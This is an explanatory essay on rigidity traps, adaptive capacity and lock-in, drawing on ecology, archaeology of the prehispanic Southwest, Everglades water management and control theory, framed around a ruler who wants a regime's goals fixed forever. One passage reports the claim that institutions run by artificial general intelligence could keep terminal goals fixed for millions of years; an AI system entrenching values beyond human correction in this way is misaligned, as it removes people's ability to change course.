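# Rigidity traps and the tradeoff between locked-in stability and adaptive capacity

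## What are rigidity traps, adaptive capacity and lock-in?

A rigidity trap is a state in which a system is so tightly connected and controlled that it cannot reorganise when conditions change. C. S. Holling, Lance Gunderson and their colleagues introduced the term in ecology in the early 2000s to describe one way a system can leave the usual cycle of growth, collapse and renewal. Later writers applied it to bureaucracies, farming regions and whole societies. A system in a rigidity trap lacks adaptive capacity, the ability to change its responses when its environment or its own needs change. Lock-in comes from a separate literature on the long-term future of humanity, where it means an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to turn out differently.

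These ideas apply to a ruler who wants a regime, meaning a ruling order and those who control it, to pursue the same goals forever. The world around the regime will keep changing as neighbours arm, harvests fail, and engineers invent new weapons and ways to communicate. Forbidding change in general to protect the goals may leave the regime without the means to answer a threat that nobody foresaw, but if the ruler allows change, the goals may change too.

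### The adaptive cycle

A rigidity trap is a departure from the adaptive cycle, a model in which a system passes through growth, conservation, release and reorganisation. *Panarchy Synopsis* (Gunderson and Holling, 2013) traces the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote of capitalism's "creative destruction", though ecologists have documented the pattern most thoroughly.

In the growth phase after a fire, fast-spreading plants colonise the open ground. They have few ties to one another and tolerate a wide range of weather. As the forest fills in, it enters the conservation phase. Wood and nutrients accumulate, and species that cope well with a variable environment lose their advantage to species that reduce the variation through their relations with one another. Newcomers find no room, growth slows, and the forest becomes, in Gunderson and Holling's words, "increasingly stable,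 but over a decreasing range of conditions".

Release can begin suddenly. Often a slow change sets off a fast one, as when the gradual ageing of a fir forest brings on an insect outbreak. The destruction continues until the outbreak or fire dies out. During reorganisation, nutrients are free, seeds germinate, and plants that the old trees had suppressed come up. Small accidents at this stage strongly affect what follows. The old forest may grow back, a new mix of species may replace it, or the site may lose so many nutrients that it can support only a poorer community.

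Three properties rise and fall over the cycle. Potential is the stock of resources, such as biomass and nutrients in a forest or skills and knowledge in an economy. Connectedness is the degree to which the parts of a system control one another and so dampen outside influences. Resilience is the size of shock a system can absorb and still keep its basic structure and function. Allison and Hobbs (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptive Capacity, and the "Lock-in Trap"*, rate each property as high or low in each phase. This allows eight combinations, four of which occur in the cycle. Holling and his colleagues identified two of the others as traps, and Allison and Hobbs proposed a third.

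| State | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | low | low | high |
| Conservation | high | high | low |
| Release | low | high | low |
| Reorganisation | high | low | high |
| Poverty trap | low | low | low |
| Rigidity trap | high | high | high |
| "Lock-in trap" (Allison and Hobbs) | low | high | high |

The cycle is a metaphor drawn from observed cases, and its phases have no fixed order. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, point out that a system can move from conservation back toward growth, or straight from growth to release. They also call collapse after a long conservation phase inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility of moving back. We therefore cannot tell from the model alone whether rigid regimes must collapse.

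Cycles also run inside larger cycles, an arrangement that Gunderson and Holling named panarchy. A patch of forest can burn and regrow while the whole forest persists. Walker and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a system that loses resilience only in small patches is more resilient than one that loses it across a whole landscape. A regime might likewise let firms, villages or ministries fail and re-form while the order above them stays the same.

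### Poverty traps and rigidity traps

In a poverty trap all three properties are low. On a hillside where people have cleared the trees and rain has carried off the soil, for example, new plants have nothing to grow from, and the few surviving ones are too scattered to hold the ground. Allison and Hobbs mention the loss of soil around the Mediterranean as a historical case, along with the collapse of the Peruvian anchoveta fishery. Researchers still dispute how much of that collapse was due to climate and how much to overfishing. A community in this condition may have people with good ideas, but it has neither the resources nor the organisation to act on them.

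In a rigidity trap, all three properties are high. The system is rich in resources, its parts tightly constrain one another, and it can withstand large shocks. Allison and Hobbs cite Holling and his colleagues' example of industrial agriculture, where command-and-control management has squeezed out diversity while power, politics and profit reinforce one another.

A rigidity trap, as Holling and his colleagues first defined it, has high resilience and can last. Its members cannot reorganise, and for a long time nothing forces them to. Many people picture the trap as a dry forest that a spark could ignite, but that forest is in the late conservation phase. This phase has the same potential and connectedness as a rigidity trap, but its resilience is low, so it can absorb only smaller shocks.

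Later accounts often describe the rigidity trap differently. *The Adaptive Cycle / Panarchy* (2012), a set of teaching slides, keeps the high resilience, with the Hindu caste system as an example, but lists potential as low. Allison and Hobbs gave this combination to their separate "lock-in trap", and the slides' table of the four phases has nearly the same wording as theirs, so the slides probably conflate the two traps. The traps are easy to confuse because "potential" can mean either stored wealth, which a rigid empire may have plenty of, or the range of futures still open to it, which may be very small.

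The more serious disagreement is about resilience. Fath, Dean and Katzmair (2015), in *Navigating the adaptive cycle*, describe a system in a rigidity trap as brittle and vulnerable to disturbance, because a few key members hold most of the influence and too little diversity remains for anything new to emerge. They also define resilience as the capacity to get through all four phases of the cycle. By that definition, a system stuck in the conservation phase is not resilient, however many shocks it survives, so part of their disagreement with the original scheme is over what "resilience" means.

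Whether tight control makes a system more likely to break is an empirical question. Redman and Kinzig (2003), in *Resilience of Past Landscapes*, think it can. They argue that connections help a society agree on a response in time, but too many constrain the response and leave the society brittle. They doubt that any single level of connectedness is best, since a society needs more of it in quiet times and more flexibility in times of change. Fath and colleagues explain how a rigid system might look strong for years and then fail. Its members hold off collapse by using up its reserves, and each delay leaves less to rebuild with. Archaeologists have tested the link between rigidity and collapse against the record of past societies, and their results need separate discussion.

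How adaptive a system looks also depends on what the observer measures. Allison and Hobbs studied the farming region of Western Australia, where farmers and governments cleared most of the native vegetation during the twentieth century. Water tables rose and brought salt toward the surface, and by the early 2000s salinity affected 16% of the region. Wheat production still grew because better crop varieties and farming methods more than made up for the damaged land. Judged by wheat production alone, the region was adapting well. But when Allison and Hobbs included resource depletion, pollution and a shrinking population, they concluded that it might be in a trap. An observer can misread a regime in the same way by looking only at its economic output or the number of revolts it has put down.

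### Robustness, resilience and adaptive capacity

The cattle country of southeastern Zimbabwe, one of the cases Walker and colleagues discuss, helps distinguish these terms, which people use almost interchangeably in ordinary speech.

Robustness means keeping a given function working under a given set of disturbances. Suppose a rancher drills a deep well. The herd's water supply is now robust to a dry season of a certain length, but the well does not help against cattle disease or a fall in the price of beef. A claim that a ranch or a regime is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which function is maintained and under which disturbances.

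The resilience of the rangeland is the amount of drought and grazing it can absorb before shrubs displace the grass and the pasture cannot easily recover. Walker and colleagues divide resilience into four parts: how far a system can change before recovery becomes difficult, how hard it is to change, how close it already is to that limit, and how larger and smaller systems affect it. A system can stay near its limit for a very long time if its controls suit the disturbances it meets. Healthy human body temperature, for example, is close to the temperature that kills, yet people rarely reach it because a hundred million years of natural selection have produced strong controls on body heat. Walker and colleagues warn against expecting as much of fisheries and farmland under modern management, which have no such history. The same caution seems right for a newly founded regime.

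Adaptive capacity is the ranchers' ability to respond differently when the old responses stop working. For instance, they might cut their herds or clear the shrubs. They made a much larger change in the early 1980s, when a severe drought struck after decades of ranching had degraded the land and the terms of trade had declined. The owners of many separate ranches took down their fences, removed the cattle and formed a few large wildlife conservancies, which they managed together for tourism and hunting. Walker and colleagues use the term "transformability" for the capacity to create a fundamentally new system, as these ranchers did, when the existing one becomes untenable.

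Whether the ranchers kept their goal when they switched from cattle to wildlife depends on what the goal was. A terminal goal is something pursued for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If the ranchers wanted to make a living from the land, cattle were a means, and the switch was tactical adaptation, which is a change of policies, methods or organisation while the terminal goal stays the same. If they valued cattle ranching for itself, they gave up their terminal goal to survive. Removing the fences would look the same to an outside observer in either case.

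The distinction also eases a puzzle that Redman and Kinzig raise about resilience. A resilient system seems to need flexibility, and therefore looser controls, but by definition it maintains its controls and structure. These requirements conflict less if different parts of the system meet them.

### Lock-in and the goals of a regime

A rigidity trap concerns what a system can do now, while lock-in concerns how many different futures remain likely. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a change from notable uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future to much less uncertainty, with only a few of the earlier possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, though this observer still could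 not predict the weather or the genes of people not yet born.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. For example, officials designed never to want a certain reform could, in a sense, carry it out, but they never will. A definition based on probability avoids this question because it requires only that the reform be very unlikely. The three concede that such a definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a good argument.

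On this definition, lock-in can happen without a rigid system, or any system at all. Human extinction is a lock-in. So is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if that makes worldwide coordination permanently impossible. A bureaucracy can also be deep in a rigidity trap without locking anything in, if it collapses a century later and leaves many futures possible. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is. It can happen gradually, since a ruling group could increase its stability over centuries.

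Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against some things and not others, such as one whose values can change only if certain people decide so. It matters just as much what a ruler is trying to keep fixed. Suppose a government's terminal goal is that everyone should honour a particular religion, and its ministries, ranks and weapons are means to that goal. One ruler might freeze the ranks and weapons and still see value drift, an unintended change in goals over time, as each generation of officials cares a little less about the faith. Another might replace every ministry and weapon while keeping the goal fixed. Both could call their regimes unchanging, but they have fixed different things, so evidence about the dangers of frozen ranks or weapons does not automatically apply to a frozen goal.

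One answer to the ruler's problem is that rigidity makes a regime fragile, because a regime that shields itself from change will eventually meet a threat it can no longer handle. A rival answer is that a regime can keep its terminal goals fixed while changing its tactics. Finnveden and colleagues believe that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could do this for millions of years.

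## Do rigid societies collapse?

Many resilience researchers think that rigidity makes collapse more likely. According to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review across several disciplines, rigidity traps erode adaptive capacity and raise the risk of collapse. A higher risk could mean that rigid societies collapse more often or sooner than flexible ones, or that they suffer more when they do. The difference matters to a ruler who wants a regime to last forever, because a regime that ends badly may still last a very long time.

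### A model of too much and too little control

*Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) presents one of the few formal models of adaptive capacity. The model represents a living system, such as a society and the natural resources it depends on, that faces changing internal demands and external shocks. How well the system adjusts depends on how tightly its parts control one another.

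A system with very loose control lacks the focus it needs to adapt, and it stays in a poverty trap. Tighter control helps until the controls begin to reinforce themselves, as when an agency responds to each failure of its rules by adding more. The system then loses the flexibility to respond in new ways and is in a rigidity trap. Adaptive capacity must therefore be greatest somewhere between the two extremes.

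When a system is in the poverty trap, an outside shock or a swing in internal demand produces a pulse of adaptive capacity. After a flood, for example, neighbours who have never worked together may rebuild a road. The pulse may fade, or it may grow and lift the system out of the trap. Carpenter and Brock find that in the rigidity trap, by contrast, too much control has already worn down adaptive capacity, which raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. A breakdown would free the system from its controls but also destroy much of what they held together.

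The model is a coherent account of how rigidity could cause collapse. Carpenter and Brock kept it general so that others could build more detailed models of particular regions on it. It is too general to show how much control is too much for an actual society, or how long a society with too much control can last.

### Three societies in the prehispanic Southwest

In *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (2008), Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues looked for the predicted link in the archaeological record. To investigate why some societies change with little suffering while others go through disaster, they compared three farming societies that had neither states nor cities. The Mimbres people lived in what is now southwestern New Mexico, the Mesa Verde people mainly in southwestern Colorado, and the Hohokam in southern Arizona, with their largest population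 around the canals of the Phoenix Basin.

Hegmon and her colleagues chose twenty variables, ten measuring how rigid each society was before its transformation and ten measuring how severe the transformation was. They ranked the three societies on each variable from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), with ties sharing a rank, and then averaged the ranks.

The rigidity variables are integration, hierarchy and conformity. Integration is a proxy for connectedness, and the researchers judged it by how many people lived in large settlements and how many shared each public building. They judged hierarchy by differences in houses and burials and by walls that kept some people out of public places. For conformity, they counted kinds of decorated pottery and compared house layouts, because they expected less variety in a society that suppresses innovation. The severity variables cover the number of people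 affected, whether they left and how abruptly, how far their way of life changed, and how much disease and violence they suffered.

| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied (CE) | 1000–1130 | 1200–1300 | 1150–1450 |
| Share of people in settlements of 50 or more | about 50% | about 30% | about 90% or more |
| Average population of those settlements | 80 | 130 | 250 |
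| Average rigidity rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| People in the region | 5,600 | 30,000 | over 40,000 |
| Health problems | sporadic | sporadic | endemic |
| Violence | slight | massacre | threat |
| Average severity rank | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The Mimbres transformation was the mildest. Some people left the region, and others moved from villages to scattered hamlets. Many of the villages were occupied again within 50 to 100 years. In the Mesa Verde region, attackers killed at least 41 people at a single village, and a major drought struck. About 10,000 people lived in the central study area in 1260, but by 1280 it was virtually empty. Many moved south and founded communities ancestral to today's Pueblo peoples.

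The Hohokam stayed where they were. Skeletons from one large site in the Phoenix Basin show anaemia, bone loss and shortened lives, and the population shrank mainly because more people died. By 1450 the canal system no longer existed.

Hegmon and her colleagues think the Hohokam stayed partly because they had nowhere to go. Earlier generations could relocate through a trading network across southern Arizona, but that network had dissolved before the population peaked. The canals also kept people by the river, since the intakes depended on nine natural reefs that raised the water level. Hunger made change even harder, because a malnourished farmer with a poor but predictable harvest cannot risk a new method that might fail, even if it would yield more on average. This account complicates the idea that rigidity comes from too many connections, because the Hohokam were tightly connected within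 their settlements but had lost their connections to people elsewhere.

The rankings for rigidity and severity match, but with only three societies, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six. The gap in rigidity between Hohokam and Mesa Verde is also smaller than it looks, because the Hohokam average omits three variables that Hegmon and her colleagues did not score for Hohokam. On the seven variables they scored for all three societies, Hohokam averages 2.4 and Mesa Verde 2.3. Hohokam's high overall rigidity comes from integration and hierarchy. On conformity, which they consider close to the definition of a rigidity trap, Hohokam scores about the same as Mimbres and well below Mesa Verde.

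Some of the agreement between rigidity and severity may also come from the choice of variables. A transformation counts as more severe when the population is larger, because more people live through it. Larger populations also tend to have bigger settlements and more hierarchy, which count as rigidity. The clearest result is the contrast between Mimbres, which ranked low on both averages, and the other two cases.

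The Zuni are a fourth society that fits the pattern. Schoon, Fabricius and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis*, compare the Hohokam canals with the farming of the Zuni, who used many methods and moved their fields as the climate changed. The Zuni system persisted and changed gradually. The canals produced more from the same land, however, and for several centuries Hohokam social networks spread the benefits widely. This comparison adds only the Zuni to the evidence, because it uses the Hohokam again.

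### The Everglades

People in the Florida Everglades, a subtropical wetland, are still living with the supposed trap. Federal, state and local governments control the surface water with canals, levees and pumps. Ruhl, Gunderson and colleagues (2018), in *Social, Legal, and Ecological Capacity for Adaptation and Transformation in the Everglades*, say the governments aim to protect cities and farms from floods and to supply water to the cities and Everglades National Park. The control has worked in economic terms. According to the teaching case *The Everglades wetlands*, it has stabilised the water for millions of city residents and a profitable farming industry.

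Governments achieved this control largely by responding to environmental events they had not foreseen, so the system did adapt for much of its history. Law later became an obstacle to further adaptation. Ruhl and colleagues found that it had provided resources for both economic development and conservation, but also produced rigid plans and continuing lawsuits that limited the response to new surprises.

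Lance Gunderson told the University of Utah that during floods, for example, litigation keeps managers from finding ways to help the wetland while removing floodwater, so they flush the water out to the coast. In 2000 the federal and state governments began a large plan to restore the ecosystem. Gunderson described it to Emory University (2018) as "sort of stuck in the muddle", with little progress after eighteen years. He also expected rising seas and extreme weather to intensify disputes over water quality and use.

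By 2015, Gunderson, Garmestani and colleagues had concluded in *Escaping a rigidity trap* that the Everglades seemed to be in such a trap. Crises had led to lawsuits and delay, but the governing arrangements had not broken down, and the same agencies went on managing the water.

Outside support and informal groups may help explain how a system this rigid could keep going. The sugar and vegetable farms rely on federal economic support. Fath and colleagues expected rigid systems to fail by using up their reserves, but a larger system can replenish those reserves. Rigidity has also led scientists, residents and officials to form small groups outside the formal system to look for solutions, which Gunderson regards as its only benefit. An authoritarian ruler might not tolerate such groups, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no larger system to subsidise it.

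### Objections to the adaptive cycle

The Everglades could collapse or stay stuck for another century. The adaptive cycle is compatible with both outcomes, which makes it hard to test. Its defenders reply that they never meant it as a predictive law. *Panarchy* (2020) presents the nested cycles as a heuristic, or aid to thought, inspired by mathematical models in economics and ecology. This is a fair defence of using the cycle to organise research, but not of using it to make forecasts.

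In 2006 Brian Walker and others tried to make ideas about resilience more precise by publishing fourteen propositions, but warned that these were too loosely defined to count as formal hypotheses. MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022) reviewed later research on the propositions in *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*. They found 627 publications that cited the 2006 article, but only 253 that clearly referred to any particular proposition. They reported that researchers had tested eleven propositions in multiple articles, substantially advanced seven and heavily criticised three, although their summary table marks only ten as tested.

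These counts measure how much attention a proposition received more than how well it held up. MathisonSlee and colleagues call a proposition "tested" if researchers examined it with a model or a case study, whether or not the results supported it. One such proposition is that the four phases of the adaptive cycle explain change in many systems, with exceptions, especially after large outside disturbances or where critical resources are lacking. Most publications simply used the cycle as a heuristic, and only a few questioned its usefulness.

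In a 2006 study of collapse and reorganisation covered by the review, Abel and colleagues found that resilience did not always decline before a collapse, although the adaptive cycle implies that it should. They also found that changes from one phase to the next were easier to identify afterwards. An observer who already knows that a society fell can usually find signs of rigidity in its last decades, but may never look for the same signs in societies that survived. Bradtmöller and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that archaeologists also find it hard to say where one phase ends and the next begins without clear boundaries in space and time.

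Schoon and colleagues accept that case studies cannot formally validate the theory. They reply that nobody can run controlled experiments on whole societies, and that researchers can still use cases to identify broad causes and check whether outcomes match the theory's predictions. Archaeology also lets researchers follow a society for centuries, far longer than most studies of living communities last. Hegmon and colleagues partly answered the charge of hindsight by stating their variables and publishing each rank, so others can recalculate the results.

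Other critics doubt that a framework from ecology suits human societies. Among the authors MathisonSlee and colleagues review, Blythe argued in 2015 that societies differ enough from ecosystems to need a separate framework. Stojanovic and colleagues worried in 2016 that the shared framework leaves out qualitative social research. Potential, connectedness and resilience describe a system as a whole, so they do not show who controls whom or who benefits from the status quo. A village bound together by mutual aid and one ruled by a landlord could score the same on connectedness.

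This omission is avoidable. Hegmon and her colleagues included hierarchy in their measure of rigidity, arguing that powerful people are often insulated from hardship and so have little reason to change anything. But their evidence still consists of walls and graves, which cannot show what people decided or why.

In *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* (2013), Boonstra and de Boer argue that studies of traps treat history as background when they should treat it as part of the cause. They compared one classic and three recent studies and concluded that traps arise when particular social and environmental events coincide. On this view, two equally rigid societies could fare differently if a drought hit one during a war and the other in peacetime.

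The usual explanation of traps largely leaves out such timing. *Human responses to social-ecological traps* points out that researchers have mostly explained traps by a lack of adaptive capacity. This explanation is nearly circular if the only evidence that a society lacked adaptive capacity is that it failed to adapt. Hegmon and her colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they measured rigidity from settlements, buildings and pottery.

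### How badly, how often and how soon

The archaeological cases modestly support the idea that a rigid society suffers more when it finally changes, but they cannot show that it is more likely to collapse. Hegmon and her colleagues write that rigidity may delay transformation but cannot prevent it forever, yet all three societies they chose had transformed, including the flexible Mimbres. To compare likelihoods, researchers would need to choose rigid and flexible societies without regard to their fates and count how many of each collapsed within, say, two centuries. The sample would have to include long-lived rigid societies such as Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers maintained hereditary ranks for about two and a half centuries.

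The limited evidence on timing does not favour the view that rigid societies fall quickly. The Hohokam Classic period lasted about three hundred years and the Mimbres Classic about 130, although archaeologists define these periods partly by styles of pottery and building, so the dates don't show how long governments lasted. The Hohokam decline was also the most gradual of the three transformations. Mesa Verde, where a whole region emptied within a generation, better fits the idea of a rigid society that remains stable and then collapses suddenly.

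Hegmon and her colleagues measured the severity of a transformation by death, illness, flight and the loss of a way of life, but a ruler may care about something else. The Mimbres came through best because they did not hold tightly to their old ways. They left their villages, changed how their households lived and stopped building their old ritual structures. A ruler who wanted to preserve those rituals for their own sake would have seen even the mildest of the three transformations as a failure.

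## Why does protection against known threats leave a system open to unknown ones?

Unlike archaeologists studying the Hohokam canals, engineers can rerun a model, changing its defences or threats one at a time, to trace how protection against one danger exposes a system to another. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Carlson and the control engineer Doyle proposed one account of how this happens. The title is their term for what happens when design or natural selection fits a system closely to a known set of hazards. The system becomes very robust to those hazards but very sensitive to flaws in its own structure and to hazards outside the set.

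### A forest built for known sparks

Carlson and Doyle imagine a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on the grid. Nothing burns if it hits an empty cell, but if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to that one through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over the places the spark might land.

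If a forester plants at random, planting more trees raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond that density, most of the trees join into one cluster, and a single spark can destroy nearly everything. A forester who knows where sparks tend to fall can do much better. In the model, sparks are common near one corner and quickly become rarer away from it. Carlson and Doyle wrote a program that starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. It plants past the critical density and reaches yields above 0.9 by forming dense patches separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks. Because firebreaks use land that could grow trees, they are worthwhile only where fires are likely, so the patches are small near the dangerous corner and large elsewhere.

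A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire into the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest makes almost no difference. The tuned forest also does badly if the pattern of sparks changes. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, the chance that a patch catches fire is proportional to its size, so the large patches, which the forester left undivided because fires there were so rare, burn more often than the small ones. The random forest does no worse than before, because nobody fitted it to any pattern of sparks. But as long as the sparks fall as expected, its fires are much larger on average than those in the tuned forest.

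Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic picture of forestry, but they see the same mixture of strength and weakness in power grids, computer networks and living cells. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. A software error crashed the main flight computer, and the rocket switched to its backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code came from the earlier Ariane 4 and had no use at that stage of the flight. A second computer protects against a breakdown of the first, but not against an error in the software they both run.

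### The cost of a frozen allocation

In a later paper, Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced the forest to a problem of dividing a budget. Threat i has probability pᵢ and receives resources rᵢ. In one version of the model, the loss from a threat is 1/rᵢ less a constant, which does not affect the best allocation. Leaving out the constant, doubling the protection halves the damage. The planner has a total budget R and wants to minimise the expected loss:

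L = Σ pᵢ/rᵢ, with Σ rᵢ = R

Devoting more resources to threat i reduces the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ². In the best allocation this rate is the same for every threat, since otherwise the planner could reduce the loss by moving resources from one threat to another. So rᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, and the lowest possible loss is (Σ√pᵢ)²/R. A threat nine times as likely as another should therefore get three times the resources.

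Suppose a ruler divides one unit of soldiers between the border and the capital. The probability of an invasion is 0.9 and that of a revolt is 0.1. The best division is 0.75 at the border and 0.25 in the capital, for an expected loss of 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. An equal split would give 2.0. Now suppose the neighbouring state makes peace while the ruler's subjects grow angry, so the two probabilities swap.

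| Soldiers at the border and in the capital | Expected loss when invasion is likely | Expected loss when revolt is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 3.73 | 1.60 |

If the soldiers stay where they are, the expected loss rises to 3.73, nearly twice that of an equal split. If the ruler moves them, the expected loss returns to 1.6. The ruler is trying to minimize expected loss in both cases, so the fragility in this example comes from refusing to adapt the allocation, a tactical choice, and not from keeping a fixed terminal goal.

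The original allocation remains better than an equal split as long as the probability of invasion stays above 0.75, so the ruler also has some room for error. If the two probabilities swap back and forth over the years and moving soldiers carries no penalty, a ruler who follows the changes does better than one who keeps an equal split, provided the soldiers are in the wrong place less than about 19% of the time.

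A ruler can respond to changed odds by moving existing resources, but this doesn't help if those resources don work against the new threat. Doyle and Carlson mention new viruses and invasive species as disturbances against which existing resources may prove useless. Soldiers, for example, can't stop a crop disease wherever they are posted, so the regime may need something it has never built. A threat the ruler never thought of gets no resources, and the formula then gives an infinite loss, which in practice means the loss of everything the threat can reach.

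The model also assumes that each kind of event has a fixed probability and that events do not influence one another, as Manning, Carlson and Doyle make explicit in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. Lightning roughly fits these assumptions, but political enemies do not, because they look for weak points. With 0.75 of the soldiers at the border, the ruler would lose 1.33 in an invasion and 4 in a revolt, so an opponent who could choose would start a revolt. Splitting the soldiers equally limits the loss to 2 in either case. A ruler with intelligent opponents therefore has reason to spread the defences more evenly than the record of past attacks alone would justify.

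Doyle and Carlson tested their model against the sizes of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. For a two-dimensional forest, the model predicts that fires of at least a given size become about half as frequent when that size quadruples, and the data closely fit this prediction. Very large fires are therefore far more common than a bell curve would suggest. But the fit is weak evidence that tuning caused the pattern. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody had optimised these forests as a whole, and that fires from before human intervention seem to follow much the same distribution.

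### The price of slack

A system can also protect itself by giving up some performance. Carlson and Doyle describe backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated how much yield this loses in the forest model. The original forester cares only about the average harvest, so one fire that burns a thousand trees is no worse than a thousand fires that burn one tree each. Newman and colleagues made the forester especially averse to large losses. On a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion. Huge fires became rare, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared.

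That safeguard reduces the harvest by less than 2%. Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that it would also protect the forest against gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because the largest patches are smaller. They also warn that slack could require a much larger sacrifice in other models. In the soldier example, an equal split raises the expected loss by a quarter while the ruler's forecast is right.

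Their result shows that the choice of objective matters even when keeping it fixed does no harm. They compare the forester to a gambler who always bets for the highest total return and is certain to go broke eventually. Similarly, a ruler who wants a regime to last forever should not maximise average wealth or military strength if doing so leaves even a small chance of ruin each year. Such a ruler should be willing to accept a lower average in exchange for a good deal of slack.

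### Bode's integral

In the forest, protection in one place leaves too little for another. A control system can even make some disturbances worse than they would be without it. A room thermostat, for example, copes well with slow changes such as nightfall. But if someone opens and closes a door every few minutes, the extra heat may arrive just after the door has closed, when the room is already warming up. The thermostat then makes the temperature swings larger, and a more powerful heater would make them larger still.

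The engineer Hendrik Bode published a precise form of this tradeoff in 1945. Disturbances come at different frequencies ω, from slow to fast. The sensitivity S(ω) is the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller, divided by its size without. A value of 0.5 means that the controller halves the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. For a system that is stable without control, Bode's sensitivity integral is

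∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and the two effects cancel when added up on a logarithmic scale across all frequencies. If an engineer halves the disturbances across one band of frequencies, the controller must double them across another band of the same width, or amplify them less across a wider one. Stein (2003) compares the engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but always leaves a mound somewhere.

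Some systems are unstable when nobody controls them, like a stick balanced upright on a hand. For these the integral is greater than zero, so there is more amplification than reduction. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) gives its value as π times the sum of the rates at which the system's unstable motions grow. A person balancing a stick faces this limit however skilful they are. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) points out that anyone with an extendable pointer can confirm that it is harder to balance.

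Stein points out that real equipment behaves predictably only up to some frequency, so engineers must fit the amplification into a limited range, although in principle they could spread it unnoticeably over an endless range of high frequencies. His main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without computer control. Design teams argued for years about who was to blame for missing the military's safety margins, when a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the margins were barely achievable. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, corrected Stein's account of what limited the equipment but confirmed the general insight. The X-29 needed an exemption from the usual margins, yet the two X-29s made 374 test flights, so a system can work well for years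 close to a hard limit.

The integral holds under strict conditions. In the form Grauer states, the system must be linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles the response. Its rules must not change over time, it must have a single input and a single output, and its response must fade quickly enough at high frequencies. The controller must also use no information about the future. Mathematicians have extended the result to delays and to systems with several inputs and outputs, but each extension has its own conditions.

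### Energy supply in a cell

*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) reports a tradeoff of this kind in living cells. In glycolysis, a cell breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that supplies it with energy. The process uses two molecules of ATP in its early steps and produces four in later ones. When ATP runs low, the first enzyme speeds up, but this uses more ATP before it yields any, so a strong response to a shortage makes the shortage worse at first.

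Chandra and colleagues built a simple model of how enzymes respond when a cell's demand for ATP changes. In the model, h is the strength of the feedback on the first enzyme, k is the speed of the later reactions, and g is the strength of a second feedback on a later enzyme. With their standard values for the other quantities, the error that remains after a change in demand is 1/(h − 1), so stronger feedback on the first enzyme holds ATP closer to its normal level. But the system settles only if h − 1 is less than k + 2g, so the error always stays above 1/(k + 2g).

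With k = 3 and no second feedback, raising h from 2 to 3 cuts the error from 1 to 1/2, but ATP fluctuates more before it settles. Raising h to 4 would cut the error to 1/3, but ATP would then rise and fall without ever settling. Biologists had studied these oscillations since the 1960s without agreeing on their purpose. In the model, they serve no purpose and are a side effect of controlling the ATP supply too tightly. Chandra and colleagues also used a version of Bode's integral to prove that more elaborate control of the first enzyme cannot remove the underlying limit.

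A cell can loosen the limit by adding a second feedback. With this feedback at g = 1, the system settles even at h = 4, but the cell has to make a more complex enzyme. Making more of the later enzymes also loosens the limit by raising k, but it uses energy. Organisms can also start responding before a disturbance arrives. Daily rhythms prepare them for changes that come at regular times, and sight and hearing warn them of others.

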